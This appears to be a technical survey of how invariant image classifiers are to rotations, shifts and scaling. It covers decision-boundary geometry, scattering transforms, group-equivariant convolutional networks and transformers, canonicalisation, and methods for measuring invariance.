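# Invariance of image classifiers to geometric transformations and the geometry of their decision boundaries

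## Images, transformations and decision boundaries

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "7". The label should usually stay the same when the object moves sideways, turns a little or comes closer to the camera. A classifier is invariant to these changes if they don't alter its label. People are fairly invariant to them, but classifiers that make few mistakes on ordinary test pictures often are not.

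Every image is a point in a high-dimensional space, and a classifier divides that space among its labels. Rotating an image moves its point, and the label changes if the point crosses the decision boundary between two labels. So a classifier's invariance depends on where that boundary lies and how it curves.

### Images as points, classifiers as scores

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each holding one number for its brightness or three for its red, green and blue. Put in a single list, these numbers are the coordinates of a point. *Transformation invariance in pattern recognition* by Simard, Le Cun and colleagues (1998) gives the example of a grey image of 16 by 16 pixels, which is a point in 256 dimensions. Three datasets supply most of the images in this field. MNIST holds 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 dimensions. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs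 in ten classes, such as cars, dogs and ships, at 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 dimensions. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs. Researchers mostly use the part with 1,000 classes and over a million training images, and commonly shrink or crop each image to 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 dimensions.

Unless stated otherwise, the distance between two images is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding pixel values. The norm of an image is its distance from an all-black image.

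Given an image $x$, a classifier with $c$ classes computes scores $f_1(x), \dots, f_c(x)$ and predicts the class with the highest score. All the images assigned to the same class form a classification region. The decision boundary between the regions of class $i$ and class $j$ is the set of images for which these two classes have equal scores and no third class scores higher. If we define $F = f_i - f_j$, the two scores are equal where $F(x) = 0$.

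The boundary distance of an image is the length of the smallest change to its pixels that changes its label. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, write it as the minimum of $\lVert r \rVert$ over all changes $r$ for which $x + r$ gets a different label from $x$. If $F$ is linear, the boundary is flat, the shortest way to it is the perpendicular, and

$$\text{distance} = \frac{|F(x)|}{\lVert \nabla F \rVert},$$

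where the gradient $\nabla F$ lists how fast $F$ rises with each pixel. Take an "image" of only two pixels, $F(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$, and the point $(3, 4)$. There $F = 9 + 16 - 5 = 20$. The gradient is $(3, 4)$, with length 5, so the distance is $20/5 = 4$. As a check, walk 4 units straight against the gradient, which is a step of $(-2.4, -3.2)$. That ends at $(0.6, 0.8)$, where $F = 1.8 + 3.2 - 5 = 0$.

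The lead must be divided by the length of its gradient because the lead alone does not determine the distance to the boundary. Multiplying $F$ by ten raises the winning class's lead at $(3, 4)$ from 20 to 200 but does not move the boundary. For the same reason, the runner-up class need not be the nearest one. If the runner-up trails by 2 and the gradient of that difference has length 1, its boundary is 2 units away, while the boundary of a class that trails by 3 with a gradient of length 3 is only 1 unit away.

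Neural networks are not linear, so for them the formula is only a local estimate. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues apply it repeatedly. They treat the scores as linear around the current point, step to where this approximation places the boundary, and repeat from there until the label changes. This finds a short path across the boundary, but it isn't guaranteed to be the shortest.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels, chosen to change the label the classifier assigns. In photographs, it can be too faint for a person to notice. Adversarial training, a common defence, alters the training images to raise the model's loss (its numerical measure of error) as much as possible within set limits, then trains the model on the altered images.

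### Transformations and the surfaces they trace

A geometric transformation moves positions in the picture. The sets of transformations that matter most here are groups, in which applying one member after another gives another member of the set, and every member has an inverse in the set. All rotations about a fixed centre form a group, but Kanbak (2017) points out in *Measuring Robustness of Classifiers to Geometric Transformations* that rotations of at most 90 degrees either way do not, since two turns of 60 degrees make one of 120.

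The standard transformation groups differ in how many parameters they have and in how much of the original shape they preserve. Brown's lecture slides, *Planar Geometry*, give the usual hierarchy, and the table below adds pure rotations.

| Group | Parameters | Where the position (x, y) goes | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations | 1 (angle θ) | (x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ) | lengths, and the centre |
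| Translations | 2 (two shifts) | (x + a, y + b) | lengths and directions |
| Similarities | 4 (angle, scale, two shifts) | rotate, multiply by a scale factor, then shift | angles |
| Affine maps | 6 | (ax + by + c, dx + ey + f) | parallel lines |
| Projective maps | 8 | two affine expressions, both divided by gx + hy + 1 | straight lines |

Affine maps add shearing and unequal stretching to the similarities. Projective maps describe how the image of a flat surface, such as a poster, changes when the camera views it from another angle. None of these groups describes how the image changes when a solid object turns to show a hidden side.

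If $t$ is a transformation and $I$ an image, the transformed image is $I_t(x) = I(t^{-1}x)$, where $x$ now stands for a position in the image. The formula uses the inverse because the value at each position in the new image comes from the position that $t$ maps to it. After a shift of three pixels to the right, for example, the value at column 10 is the old value at column 7.

The transformation manifold of an image is the set of points in pixel space produced by applying every transformation in a group to that image. It is a curve for rotations and a four-dimensional surface for shifts, rotation and scaling combined. Its dimension normally equals the number of transformation parameters, but symmetry can lower it. For example, a plain disc looks the same at every angle, so its manifold under rotation is a single point.

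These surfaces bend sharply. In *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance*, Simard, Le Cun and Denker give the example of a "3" sliding upwards: a pixel above its middle turns from black to white three times, once for each stroke that passes. Motion along a straight line in pixel space could not do this, because each pixel would only get steadily lighter or darker.

Pixel distance is therefore a poor guide to how much a picture has changed. A black image with a white vertical line, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, has a norm of $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5. Shifting the line sideways by one pixel turns 20 pixels black and 20 others white, so the distance between the two images is $\sqrt{40}$, or about 6.3, which is more than the norm of the original image. Shifting the line by ten pixels gives the same distance. Rotation has the same effect away from the centre. A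 ten-degree rotation moves a detail 100 pixels from the centre by about 17 pixels, enough that fine texture such as fur or brickwork no longer lines up with the original.

Simard and his co-authors show how this causes errors in a program that labels a digit by finding the nearest stored example. Their thick, slanted "9" is closer to a "4" than to a thin, upright "9", so the program mislabels it. Fawzi and Frossard (2015) note in *Manitest* that once an object no longer overlaps its old position, pixel distance is the same for a slight shift as for a large shift with a rotation. They instead measure distance along the transformation manifold by adding up many small steps. Their invariance score is the length of the shortest such path to an image that the classifier labels differently, divided by the original image's norm.

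A rotation that a person would hardly notice can thus move an image much further than its boundary distance. This doesn't necessarily change the label, because the boundary distance is measured in the direction where the boundary is closest, and the boundary may be far away in the direction the rotation moves the image.

A computer can carry out few of these transformations exactly. Rotating a pixel grid by ten degrees puts the new positions between the old ones, so the software has to estimate the missing values. Kanbak's method traces each new pixel back to its source position and blends the four nearest old pixels, which is called bilinear interpolation. This blurs the image. For example, shifting a row of alternating 0s and 1s by half a pixel turns every value into 0.5, and shifting it back can't recover the pattern. Quarter turns of a square image are exact because they only rearrange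 pixels, which is why *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) concentrates on them.

Rotating a square image within a fixed frame cuts off parts of the picture and leaves blank triangles in the corners of the frame. Fawzi and Frossard fill these with zeros, which is harmless on MNIST because the background is already black. On photographs the triangles are conspicuous, and a classifier may react to them instead of to the rotation. *Learning Equivariant Representations* (2020) avoids this by cropping rotated house numbers from larger street photographs, so that real scenery fills the corners. A 32-layer network still had an error of 5.39% on the rotated digits, against 2.09% on the originals, even without the classes 6 and 9, so blank corners cannot fully explain such losses in accuracy.

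### Invariance, equivariance and accuracy

The label is invariant if the highest-scoring class stays the same. Invariance of the scores is stricter, because all $c$ scores must keep their values. If tilting an image changes its scores from $(5, 1, 0)$ to $(2, 1.5, 0)$, the label stays the same, but the top class's lead falls from 4 to 0.5, and a little more tilt may change the label.

Equivariance is a property of features, the intermediate numbers that a network computes on the way to its scores. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) defines features $\phi$ as equivariant to a transformation $t$ if the same map $M_t$ satisfies $\phi(I_t) = M_t\,\phi(I)$ for every image $I$, at least approximately. Invariance is the special case in which $M_t$ changes nothing. Lenc and Vedaldi also want $M_t$ to be simple, preferably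 linear. Otherwise, any features that allow a full reconstruction of the image would be equivariant, because $M_t$ could reconstruct the image, transform it, and compute the features again.

Schlesinger and colleagues use the Sobel filter, which measures how brightness changes from left to right, as a small example. Rotating an image by 180 degrees rotates the filter's output and reverses its sign, so a fixed rule converts the old output into the new one. No such rule exists for a 90-degree rotation, because the filter then responds to edges that it previously missed. They ran all 65,536 two-valued images of 4 by 4 pixels through the filter, coarsened the outputs, and computed how far the outputs before and after rotation determine each other on a scale from 0 to 1. The result was 1 at 180 degrees and about 0.195 at 90 degrees.

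Accuracy on transformed images is the share of rotated, shifted or rescaled test images that a classifier labels correctly. A classifier can score low on this measure and high on invariance, or the reverse. A program that labels every image "7" is perfectly invariant but correct on only about a tenth of MNIST. Conversely, a classifier with 90% accuracy on both upright images and their tilted copies may change its label on a fifth of the images, if its mistakes fall on different images in the two sets. Accuracy on untransformed images is an even weaker guide to invariance. Fawzi and Frossard found classifiers with nearly equal test error and clearly different invariance scores.

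### When invariance does harm

A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so the two digits lie on or very near the same rotation curve. Any boundary that separates them must cut that curve, so a classifier that is invariant to every rotation has to give both the same label. Simard, Le Cun and Denker noticed this and built their distance measure to tolerate only small rotations.

Experiments show that rotation invariance can make 6s and 9s hard to tell apart. *Rotation and Translation Invariant Representation Learning with Implicit Neural Representations* (2023) describes a system that groups rotated MNIST digits without labels. It did badly on 6s and 9s, and its overall accuracy rose markedly when the researchers removed the 9s. The size of the problem depends on the typeface or handwriting. A handwritten 9 often differs from an inverted 6 in its tail, but on house numbers the two are usually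 identical. Digits such as 0, 1 and 8 can be rotated without being mistaken for other digits. The method in *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021), which learns a separate range of rotations for each class, learned wide ranges for those three. An earlier method with one range for all classes lost accuracy because its range was too wide for the 6s and 9s.

Rotation invariance can make a task harder even when the classes don't include both 6 and 9, which rotation can turn into each other. *Self-supervised Label Augmentation via Input Transformations* (2019) gives pairs of digit classes that a flat boundary can separate when the digits are upright, but not once rotated copies are added.

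*Learning Invariances in Neural Networks* (2020) argues that most real problems fall between tasks that require full invariance and tasks that require none, such as predicting the angle of a picture. For rotation, these intermediate tasks usually require tolerance within a range, say 30 degrees either way. Such a range is not a group, so the mathematics of exact invariance applies only approximately.

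### Networks, augmentation and the belief before 2015

Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, perhaps 5 by 5, across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. Shifting the input therefore shifts the output, so convolution is equivariant to translation, "barring boundary and sampling effects", as Lenc and Vedaldi put it. Convolution has no comparable property for rotation. Pooling shrinks the grid of outputs by replacing each small block with its maximum or average. If a strong response moves within its block, the maximum stays the same. Vision transformers, a later design, cut the image into square patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers with a code for its position, and repeatedly mix information among all the patches.

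Data augmentation adds randomly transformed copies of the training images, with their original labels, to the training set without changing the network's design. In *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Rotational Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), networks trained on upright MNIST digits lost about 55% in accuracy on rotated ones, while networks trained on rotated digits lost only 1% to 2% on upright ones.

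Before 2015 it was a common and reasonable view, with little measurement to challenge it, that convolution, pooling and data augmentation largely supply invariance. Convolution turns a shift of the object into a shift of the features. Pooling absorbs small shifts, and a stack of such layers should absorb larger ones. Augmentation can then handle the rotations and changes of size that the architecture does not. Lenc and Vedaldi report that deep convolutional networks were "deemed to build an increasing amount of invariance layer after layer", though they treat this as a design aim that a given network may miss. Augmentation was routine by 2015, but Fawzi and Frossard wrote that its effect on invariance still lacked a quantitative account. Later tests counted against the common view. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reproduces an example in which a strong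 network labels a CIFAR-10 car a dog after a rotation of at most 30 degrees and a shift of at most 3 pixels.

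## Networks designed for invariance since 2012

A network can be built so that its invariance to rotation holds for every image, whatever weights training produces. Convolution and pooling do not provide this invariance, and data augmentation only encourages it. The simplest design averages the network's output over all transformed versions of an image. Other designs compute features that rotate with the image and pool them at the end, or rotate every image to a standard pose before classifying it.

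### Averaging over a group

Take any function $g$ of an image and a finite transformation group $G$ with $|G|$ members, and average $g$ over all the transformed versions of the image:

$$\bar g(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{t \in G} g(tx).$$

Transforming $x$ first only reorders the terms, so $\bar g$ is exactly invariant. If $g$ gives the scores of a classifier and $G$ is the four quarter turns, computing $\bar g$ requires four runs of the classifier per image.

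If $g$ is linear, the averaging destroys most of the information. For example, suppose $g$ returns the image unchanged, and take images of 2 by 2 pixels with two white pixels (1) and two black ones (0). Averaging over the quarter turns gives 0.5 at every pixel, whether the white pixels are side by side or on a diagonal. A nonlinear $g$ can preserve the difference between these two images. Let $g$ be the product of the top two pixels. If the white pixels are side by side, this product is 1 in one of the four orientations and 0 in the others, so the average is 0.25. If they are on a diagonal, the product is always 0, and so is the average.

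### The scattering transform

Mallat (2011), in *Group Invariant Scattering*, looked for a nonlinear step that makes features invariant to shifts and nearly unchanged under small deformations. Both properties matter for recognizing handwriting, where the shape of a 3 varies from writer to writer. But a classifier should not be fully invariant to deformation, because enough bending turns a 1 into a 7.

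An older method, the Fourier transform, writes an image as a sum of waves whose strengths stay the same when the image shifts, but not when its size changes. Mallat shows that a slight enlargement moves each wave to a new frequency, by an amount that grows with the frequency. A 1% change of size moves a wave at frequency 10 by 0.1 and a wave at frequency 200 by 2, so the strengths of the high-frequency waves, which carry the fine detail, no longer match those of the original image.

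The scattering transform uses wavelets, which are short waves that die away after a few oscillations. Each wavelet responds to a band of frequencies, and the bands are wider for finer detail, so a small stretch changes the responses only a little. Bruna and Mallat (2012), in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, built an image classifier on this idea, using filters that are fixed in advance.

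1. Convolve the image with wavelets of several sizes, each in six directions.
2. Take the modulus of every response. The wavelets are complex-valued, so each one is really a pair of filters, and the modulus is the square root of the sum of their squared outputs. It measures how strongly a pattern is present near a point. Without this step the averages would be useless, because the positive and negative parts of a wavelet cancel and its responses average to zero on every image.
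3. Average the result over a window $2^J$ pixels wide. This makes it nearly invariant to shifts much smaller than the window.
4. Recover some of what the averaging lost. Take the map of strengths from step 2, before averaging, and put it through a second round of filtering, modulus and averaging.

With $\star$ for convolution, $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$ for the wavelets and $\phi_J$ for the averaging window, a feature from the second round is

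$$\big|\,|x \star \psi_1| \star \psi_2\,\big| \star \phi_J .$$

More rounds are possible but add little. On a collection of photographs, features from at most three rounds held about 99% of the images' energy (the sum of their squared values). Adding the second round, however, cut errors on MNIST by about 30%.

The transform comes with a bound on how much its features can change. Let a deformation move the detail at position $u$ by $\tau(u)$, and call the deformed image $x_\tau$. For features from up to $m$ rounds, and leaving out a term that is negligible for smooth deformations,

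$$\lVert S(x_\tau) - S(x) \rVert \le C\, m\, \lVert x \rVert \left( \frac{\max|\tau|}{2^J} + \max|\nabla\tau| \right).$$

The left side is the distance between the two sets of features. On the right, $C$ is a constant and $\lVert x \rVert$ is the norm of the image. The term $\max|\tau|$ is the furthest that any detail moves. It is divided by the window's width, so large movements count for less when the window is wide. The term $\max|\nabla\tau|$ measures how much the movement differs from one point to the next, and so how strongly the image stretches, shears or turns.

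A uniform shift of 3 pixels involves no stretching, so the bracket is 3/8, or 0.375, for an 8-pixel window and about 0.09 for a 32-pixel one. A 2% stretch of an image 100 pixels wide moves the far edge by 2 pixels, so the bracket is 0.27 for the 8-pixel window and about 0.08 for the 32-pixel one. For this stretch, the bracket can't fall below 0.02, however large the window is. Rotating an image by ten degrees also makes the second term about 0.17 at any window size, so the transform is stable to small rotations but not invariant to them.

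Bruna and Mallat report that widening the window can never move the features of two images further apart, and that it tends to bring different classes closer together along with different versions of the same object. The best window was 8 pixels for digits and the whole image for photographs of materials, where position doesn't matter.

With all 60,000 MNIST training digits, the best scattering classifier had an error of 0.43%, against 0.53% for a convolutional network that learned its filters. With only 300 training digits, the gap widened to 4.7% against 7.18%. On randomly rotated digits, the error was 4.4%, against 8.8% for the convolutional network. Much of the tolerance to rotation came from the classifier on top, which learned the main directions in which each class varies and ignored differences along them. In a test without the 9s, random rotation raised the error from 0.8% to 3.3%,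 while rescaling by a factor of up to $\sqrt{2}$ raised it only to 1%.

Mallat's theory can also supply true rotation invariance, through a second scattering over the angles of the wavelets. But objects in photographs vary in ways that no small group of transformations describes. Bruna and Mallat accepted that fixed wavelets would not be enough for these variations, and suggested using learned filters after the first two layers. *On the Shift Invariance of Max Pooling Feature Maps* (2022) lists several such hybrids, including one by Zarka and colleagues that outperformed AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Fawzi and Frossard measured the scattering transform's invariance score directly.

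### Group convolution

Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, kept the learned filters and changed the convolution. A group convolution turns each filter as well as sliding it across the image. For the group of whole-pixel shifts and quarter turns, which mathematicians call p4, one filter $\psi$ produces four maps from an image $f$:

$$m_k(u) = \sum_y f(y)\,\psi\big(R^{-k}(y-u)\big), \qquad k = 0, 1, 2, 3.$$

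Here $R$ is a quarter turn, $u$ is the position in the map, and $k$ counts how many times the filter has turned.

For example, a filter might add each pixel's value to that of its right-hand neighbour. Turning it anticlockwise in quarter turns gives three more filters, which use the neighbour above, to the left and below, and each of the four filters produces a map. If the image is black except for two white pixels side by side, the maps have the values $(2, 1, 1, 1)$ at the left white pixel, because only the unturned filter covers both white pixels. A quarter turn of the image anticlockwise about that pixel moves its white neighbour from the right to above, and the values become $(1, 2, 1, 1)$. Across the whole image, each map turns with the picture and moves to the next place in the cycle of four, which makes the layer equivariant.

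Later layers take four maps as input, so their filters have four slices $\psi_0, \dots, \psi_3$, and turning such a filter has to cycle the slices as well:

$$m'_k(u) = \sum_{j=0}^{3} \sum_y m_j(y)\,\psi_{j-k}\big(R^{-k}(y-u)\big),$$

where $j-k$ wraps round from $-1$ to 3. Suppose a second-layer filter looks for a strong value in map 0 at one point and another in map 1 two pixels to the right. Its first turned copy looks for a strong value in map 1 and another in map 2 two pixels above. Both describe the same arrangement of parts, seen at different angles.

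The network becomes invariant only in its last two steps. It first takes the largest of the four values at each position, which in the example is 2 both before and after the turn. This gives one map that turns with the image. Pooling over positions then gives numbers that a quarter turn does not change. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) shows a use for skipping the last step. If the task is to mark regions of a tissue sample, the output should turn with the image, so the network keeps the map.

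Cohen and Welling tested the design on rotated MNIST, a standard set of 62,000 digits turned by random angles over the full circle. An ordinary seven-layer network had an error of 5.03%. With group convolutions and about the same number of parameters, the error fell to 2.28%, against 3.98% for the best earlier method. A version that took the maximum over rotations after every layer had an error of 3.21%. It detected edges but discarded their orientation relative to their neighbours, a milder form of the information loss caused by plain averaging. *Exploiting Learned Symmetries in Group Equivariant Convolutions* (2021) and *Attentive Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2020) both reproduced these results and improved on them, the first with a more efficient filter and the second by letting the network weight positions and orientations.

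Cohen and Welling halved the number of filters to keep the parameter count steady, but each remaining filter produces four maps. A layer therefore has twice as many input maps and twice as many output maps, so it needs about four times as many multiplications.

The design also helped on CIFAR-10, where most objects are upright. A 44-layer network with quarter turns and mirror images built in had an error of 6.46%, against 9.45% for the ordinary version. Training both on flipped and slightly shifted copies of the images narrowed the gap, with errors of 4.94% and 5.61%. Networks can evidently learn some of what the design supplies from the data instead, and researchers began studying this overlap in earnest after 2020.

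Quarter turns are convenient because they only rearrange a filter's weights. Finer angles need a filter whose values are known between the pixels. A steerable filter is one whose turned versions are all weighted sums of a few fixed filters. The standard example measures the slope of a slightly blurred image. If $G_x$ measures the slope from left to right and $G_y$ from bottom to top, the slope at angle $\theta$ is

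$$G_\theta = \cos\theta\; G_x + \sin\theta\; G_y .$$

The filter at 30 degrees is $0.87\,G_x + 0.5\,G_y$, so convolving the image with $G_x$ and $G_y$ is enough to compute the response at every angle. Networks build their learned filters from such families. *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning* (2025) uses a network with eight angles on rotated MNIST and describes it as exactly equivariant to rotations by multiples of 45 degrees and approximately equivariant to rotations in between. On real pixels, even the 45-degree case is approximate, because rotating the image by that angle requires interpolation.

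### Turning the image to a standard pose

Canonicalisation leaves the classifier alone and changes its input. A first program estimates the pose of the object, a second step undoes it, and the classifier sees every object in the same position. If $h(x)$ is the estimated transformation and $p$ the classifier, the output is $p\big(h(x)^{-1}x\big)$. This is exactly invariant if the estimate follows the image, that is, if $h(tx) = t\,h(x)$ for every $t$ in the group. Then

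$$h(tx)^{-1}\,tx = h(x)^{-1}\,t^{-1}\,t\,x = h(x)^{-1}x,$$

and the classifier receives the same input whatever $t$ was.

For shifts, Bruna and Mallat describe an old version of this method, which finds the point where some filter responds most strongly and moves that point to a fixed place. Unlike averaging, this discards only the object's position, but they prove that it is as unstable to deformation as the Fourier transform. Also, if the filter responds almost equally at two points, a tiny change to the image can switch which response is strongest and so move the whole picture. With rotation, the estimated angle can jump in the same way for objects that look alike at several angles, such as a 0 or a plain disc.

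In *Spatial Transformer Networks* (2015), Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues made the pose estimate learnable. A small network takes the image and outputs the six numbers of an affine map, the software resamples the image with that map, and the classifier's errors train both parts together. The estimate tends to follow changes in the image's pose, but training does not guarantee this. Kaba, Mondal and colleagues guaranteed it in *Equivariance with Learned Canonicalization Functions* (2023) by making the estimator itself an equivariant network. With group convolution, the estimator can simply pick whichever of the four maps has the largest total, since a quarter turn of the image moves that total to the next map.

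Turning each image to a standard pose before classifying it requires one small extra network and a single run of the classifier, while averaging over quarter turns requires four runs. The classifier does not have to change, so the method can be used with a large network that somebody else has trained. It helps only if the classifier can already recognize images in the standard pose, so a network trained on upright photographs gains nothing if the extra network turns every photograph upside down.

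### Equivariant vision transformers

Spatial transformers are unrelated to vision transformers, as Ông and Bökman (2026) point out in *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)*. The step in which a vision transformer mixes information among its patches does not depend on their order, so rotating the image would not disrupt it. Rotation would disrupt the other parts, because it also turns the content of each patch, and the code for the patch's position still refers to the old layout.

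Fu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer*, make each part of the transformer equivariant. A group convolution converts each patch into one set of features per orientation. The later layers share their weights across orientations in the same cyclic pattern as before. Attention compares two patches by summing the products of their corresponding features, and this sum does not change when both sets of features cycle together. Patches that a quarter turn would exchange receive the same position code, so an image of 14 by 14 patches has 49 codes instead of 196, and its four corners share one.

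Their main test was ImageNet. The Swin transformer in the table is a variant that works on local windows, and DeiT-B has the ViT-B architecture but was trained differently.

| Model | Built-in symmetry | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | none | 22 | 78.23 |
| ViT-S | quarter turns and mirror images | 17 | 78.69 |
| ViT-B | none | 87 | 77.18 |
| ViT-B | quarter turns and mirror images | 38 | 80.28 |
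| DeiT-B | none | 86 | 81.80 |
| Swin-T | none | 28 | 80.99 |
| Swin-T | quarter turns | 28 | 82.07 |
| Swin-T | quarter turns and mirror images | 31 | 81.10 |

The 3.1-point gain for ViT-B is weak evidence, because the plain ViT-B did worse than the much smaller ViT-S, which suggests that it was poorly trained. DeiT-B, which has no built-in rotation symmetry, beat both versions of ViT-B. The Swin result is better evidence, since its baseline is sound and the parameter count did not change, although adding mirror images removed most of the gain. Because ImageNet photographs are mostly upright, these figures measure the effect of symmetry on ordinary accuracy, not on accuracy under rotation. Reducing the parameter count did not reduce the number of multiplications, because the shared weights still fill a full-sized matrix.

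Ông and Bökman's construction covers any finite group of rotations and reflections about a point. With hexagonal patches, for instance, it handles turns of 60 degrees. They tested it on PatternNet, a set of 30,400 aerial photographs in 38 classes. Aerial photographs are a fair test because the things they show, such as runways, have no natural upright position. The ordinary transformer did clearly worse than the equivariant ones when trained on a tenth of the training data, or 64 images per class, but the models were practically indistinguishable when trained on all of it. All of them had at most 0.5 million parameters, so the experiment is weak evidence about models of the size in use.

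A weaker aim is to make the position codes change only slowly as the image turns. In *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations*, Santomauro, Portinale and Leonardi (2026) study codes computed from the similarities between patches. They prove that, for small angles, the change in these codes is at most proportional to the angle. But the theorem applies to rotations of the lists of numbers that represent the patches. It does not cover rotating the image itself, which also moves pixels from one patch to another.

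The experiments compared similarity codes with ordinary learned codes in small transformers trained only on upright images and tested on rotated ones. On arrows pointing in four directions, accuracy after a 25-degree turn was 82.5% with similarity codes and 33.5% with learned ones. On pictures of clothing, the similarity codes led by 64.6% to 58.2% at 15 degrees but trailed by 23.8% to 32.8% at 30 degrees. On simple shapes, they fell behind at 45 degrees. The similarity codes therefore help with small tilts, but the models using them are far from invariant, since they misclassified about a third of the clothing images at 15 degrees.

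### What symmetry saves in training data

Building a symmetry into a network is useful because the network then does not have to learn it from examples. *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* (Elesedy and Zaidi, 2021) made this precise with the averaging formula. Suppose the right answer for an image is 1 in all four orientations, all four are equally common, and a model predicts 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.4. Its mean squared error is 0.125. The averaged model predicts 0.7 for every orientation, so its mean squared error is 0.09. The difference, 0.035, is the variance of the four original predictions. Averaging therefore never increases the mean squared error when the symmetry is real, and it reduces the error whenever the model is not already invariant.

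For linear regression, the benefit of invariance can be calculated. A linear model of a 28 by 28 image has 784 weights. Invariance to quarter turns forces them to be equal in groups of four, which leaves 196 free weights. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed, the error due to noise in the training data is proportional to the number of free weights, so averaging the fitted model over the four rotations removes three quarters of this error. However, the averaged model can respond only to the average of the four rotated images.

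Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, extended the analysis to kernel regression, a nonlinear method that predicts from an input's similarity to the training examples. For a finite group, building in invariance is equivalent to multiplying the number of examples by the size of the group. For example, a thousand labelled images with invariance to quarter turns are as useful as four thousand without it. The gain is greater for a continuous group, such as all rotations, because the problem loses a dimension and the error falls faster as examples are added. Fu and colleagues derived a bound for their transformer that agrees with the finite case. Its main term is divided by the square root of the group's size, as it would be if the number of examples were multiplied by that size.

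These results explain why the advantage on PatternNet disappeared with the full training set. Quadrupling the data matters a great deal at 64 images per class but much less at 640. The results do not explain why, with a tenth of the data, a group of six transformations did slightly better than a group of twelve that contains it, since the theory would favour the larger group. Ông and Bökman conjecture that large groups leave too few of a network's features free to be invariant.

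### Where the guarantees stop

An exact guarantee covers only the transformations in the group. A network built for quarter turns gives an image the same scores at 10, 100, 190 and 280 degrees, but its design does not relate the scores at 10 degrees to those at 0. On rotated MNIST, the network had to learn the angles in between from the training digits. Similarly, Cohen and Welling note that when a network keeps only every second value of a map, it remains equivariant only to shifts by multiples of two pixels. Later anti-aliasing designs address this weakness.

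The proofs also require that no part of the image is lost. Cohen and Welling treat an image as an endless grid that is zero outside its frame. But rotating a square photograph by 45 degrees within its frame cuts off about 17% of it. Rotating it back does not restore the missing part, so these rotations do not form a group and the guarantee does not apply.

The chosen group of transformations can be too large for the task. A network invariant to half turns, for example, cannot tell a 6 from a 9. Ông and Bökman prove that, for a fixed architecture, a larger group can only narrow the set of functions a network can compute. They suggest imposing a large group in the early layers, or early in training, and relaxing it later. That would suit photographs, where edges may run in any direction but larger objects such as houses are usually upright.

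The guarantee also has a limited effect on the decision boundary. If a classifier is invariant to quarter turns, rotating every image by a quarter turn maps each classification region onto itself. Quarter turns only rearrange pixels, so they preserve distances between images. An image is therefore equally far from the boundary in all four orientations, but that distance may still be very short.

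## Measuring invariance by the smallest label-changing transformation since 2015

Most trained classifiers are not guaranteed to be invariant, so researchers have to measure their invariance. Early methods recorded how a network's internal features respond to transformed images. In 2015, Fawzi and Frossard instead looked for the smallest transformation that changes the classifier's label.

### Responses of hidden units

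In *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009) treated each hidden unit (a single feature) as a pattern detector. A unit "fires" when its value passes a threshold, set so that it fires on 1% of random inputs. They took the inputs that excite the unit most, transformed them slightly, and measured how often it still fired. The unit's score is this rate divided by its rate on random inputs, which prevents a unit that fires at everything from looking perfectly invariant. A unit that fires on 30% of the transformed inputs scores 0.30/0.01 = 30, and the maximum is 100.

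Some of the transformed inputs were computer-generated stripes. Others came from video at 60 frames a second, in which the same patch shows the scene slightly shifted or rotated a few frames later. Video also captures solid objects turning to show another side, which can't be reproduced by rearranging the pixels of a single picture.

Invariance rose only modestly with depth in stacked autoencoders, which learn layer by layer to reproduce their input, and the constraints on the weights during training mattered more than depth. It rose sharply with depth in convolutional deep belief networks, which pool over neighbouring positions. These results were early evidence that invariance builds up with depth, but they also suggested that stacking layers is not enough without something like pooling.

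Lenc and Vedaldi fitted a linear map at each of AlexNet's five convolutional layers to undo the effect of a transformation on the features. Rotating ImageNet images by 90° raised the network's error from 43% to 75%. Applying the map after the first layer reduced the error to 44%, while applying it after the fifth reduced it only to 53%. The early layers therefore keep nearly all the information about a rotated image in an easily recoverable form, and the later layers keep less.

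They also measured the share of channels (feature maps) that they could leave uncorrected, apart from rescaling, before classification worsened by more than 5%. For mirror images, this share rose from 54% in the first layer to over 99% in the fifth. For quarter turns, it was 44% in the first layer, 11% in the second and 22% in the fifth. Invariance therefore increased with depth for mirror images, which were common in training, but not for quarter turns, which were rare.

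Neither method determines whether the label changes, because later layers may ignore a unit that varies a lot, or add up small changes in many units that each look stable. The methods also don't give the size of the transformation needed to change the label. Rotating the image until the label changes measures that size directly. *Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (Bunne, Rahmann and Wolf, 2018) did this with AlexNet and a ResNet, varying one kind of transformation at a time. The limits depended on the class. Rotation hardly affected the prediction for an orange, while for some symmetric objects the network's confidence fell and then recovered at 180 degrees. But separate limits for angle, shift and zoom can miss a combination of small changes in all three that changes the label.

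### Distance along the transformation manifold

Finding the smallest combination of shifts, rotations and changes of size requires a common unit, which the parameters themselves do not provide. A rotation of 0.1 radians and a shift of 0.1 pixels have the same numerical size, but the rotation moves the edge of an MNIST digit's frame by more than a pixel, while the shift is practically invisible. Measuring the angle in degrees would also make the number for the same rotation 57 times larger. The difference in pixel values between the original and transformed images is also a poor measure, because it stops growing once an object no longer overlaps its old position.

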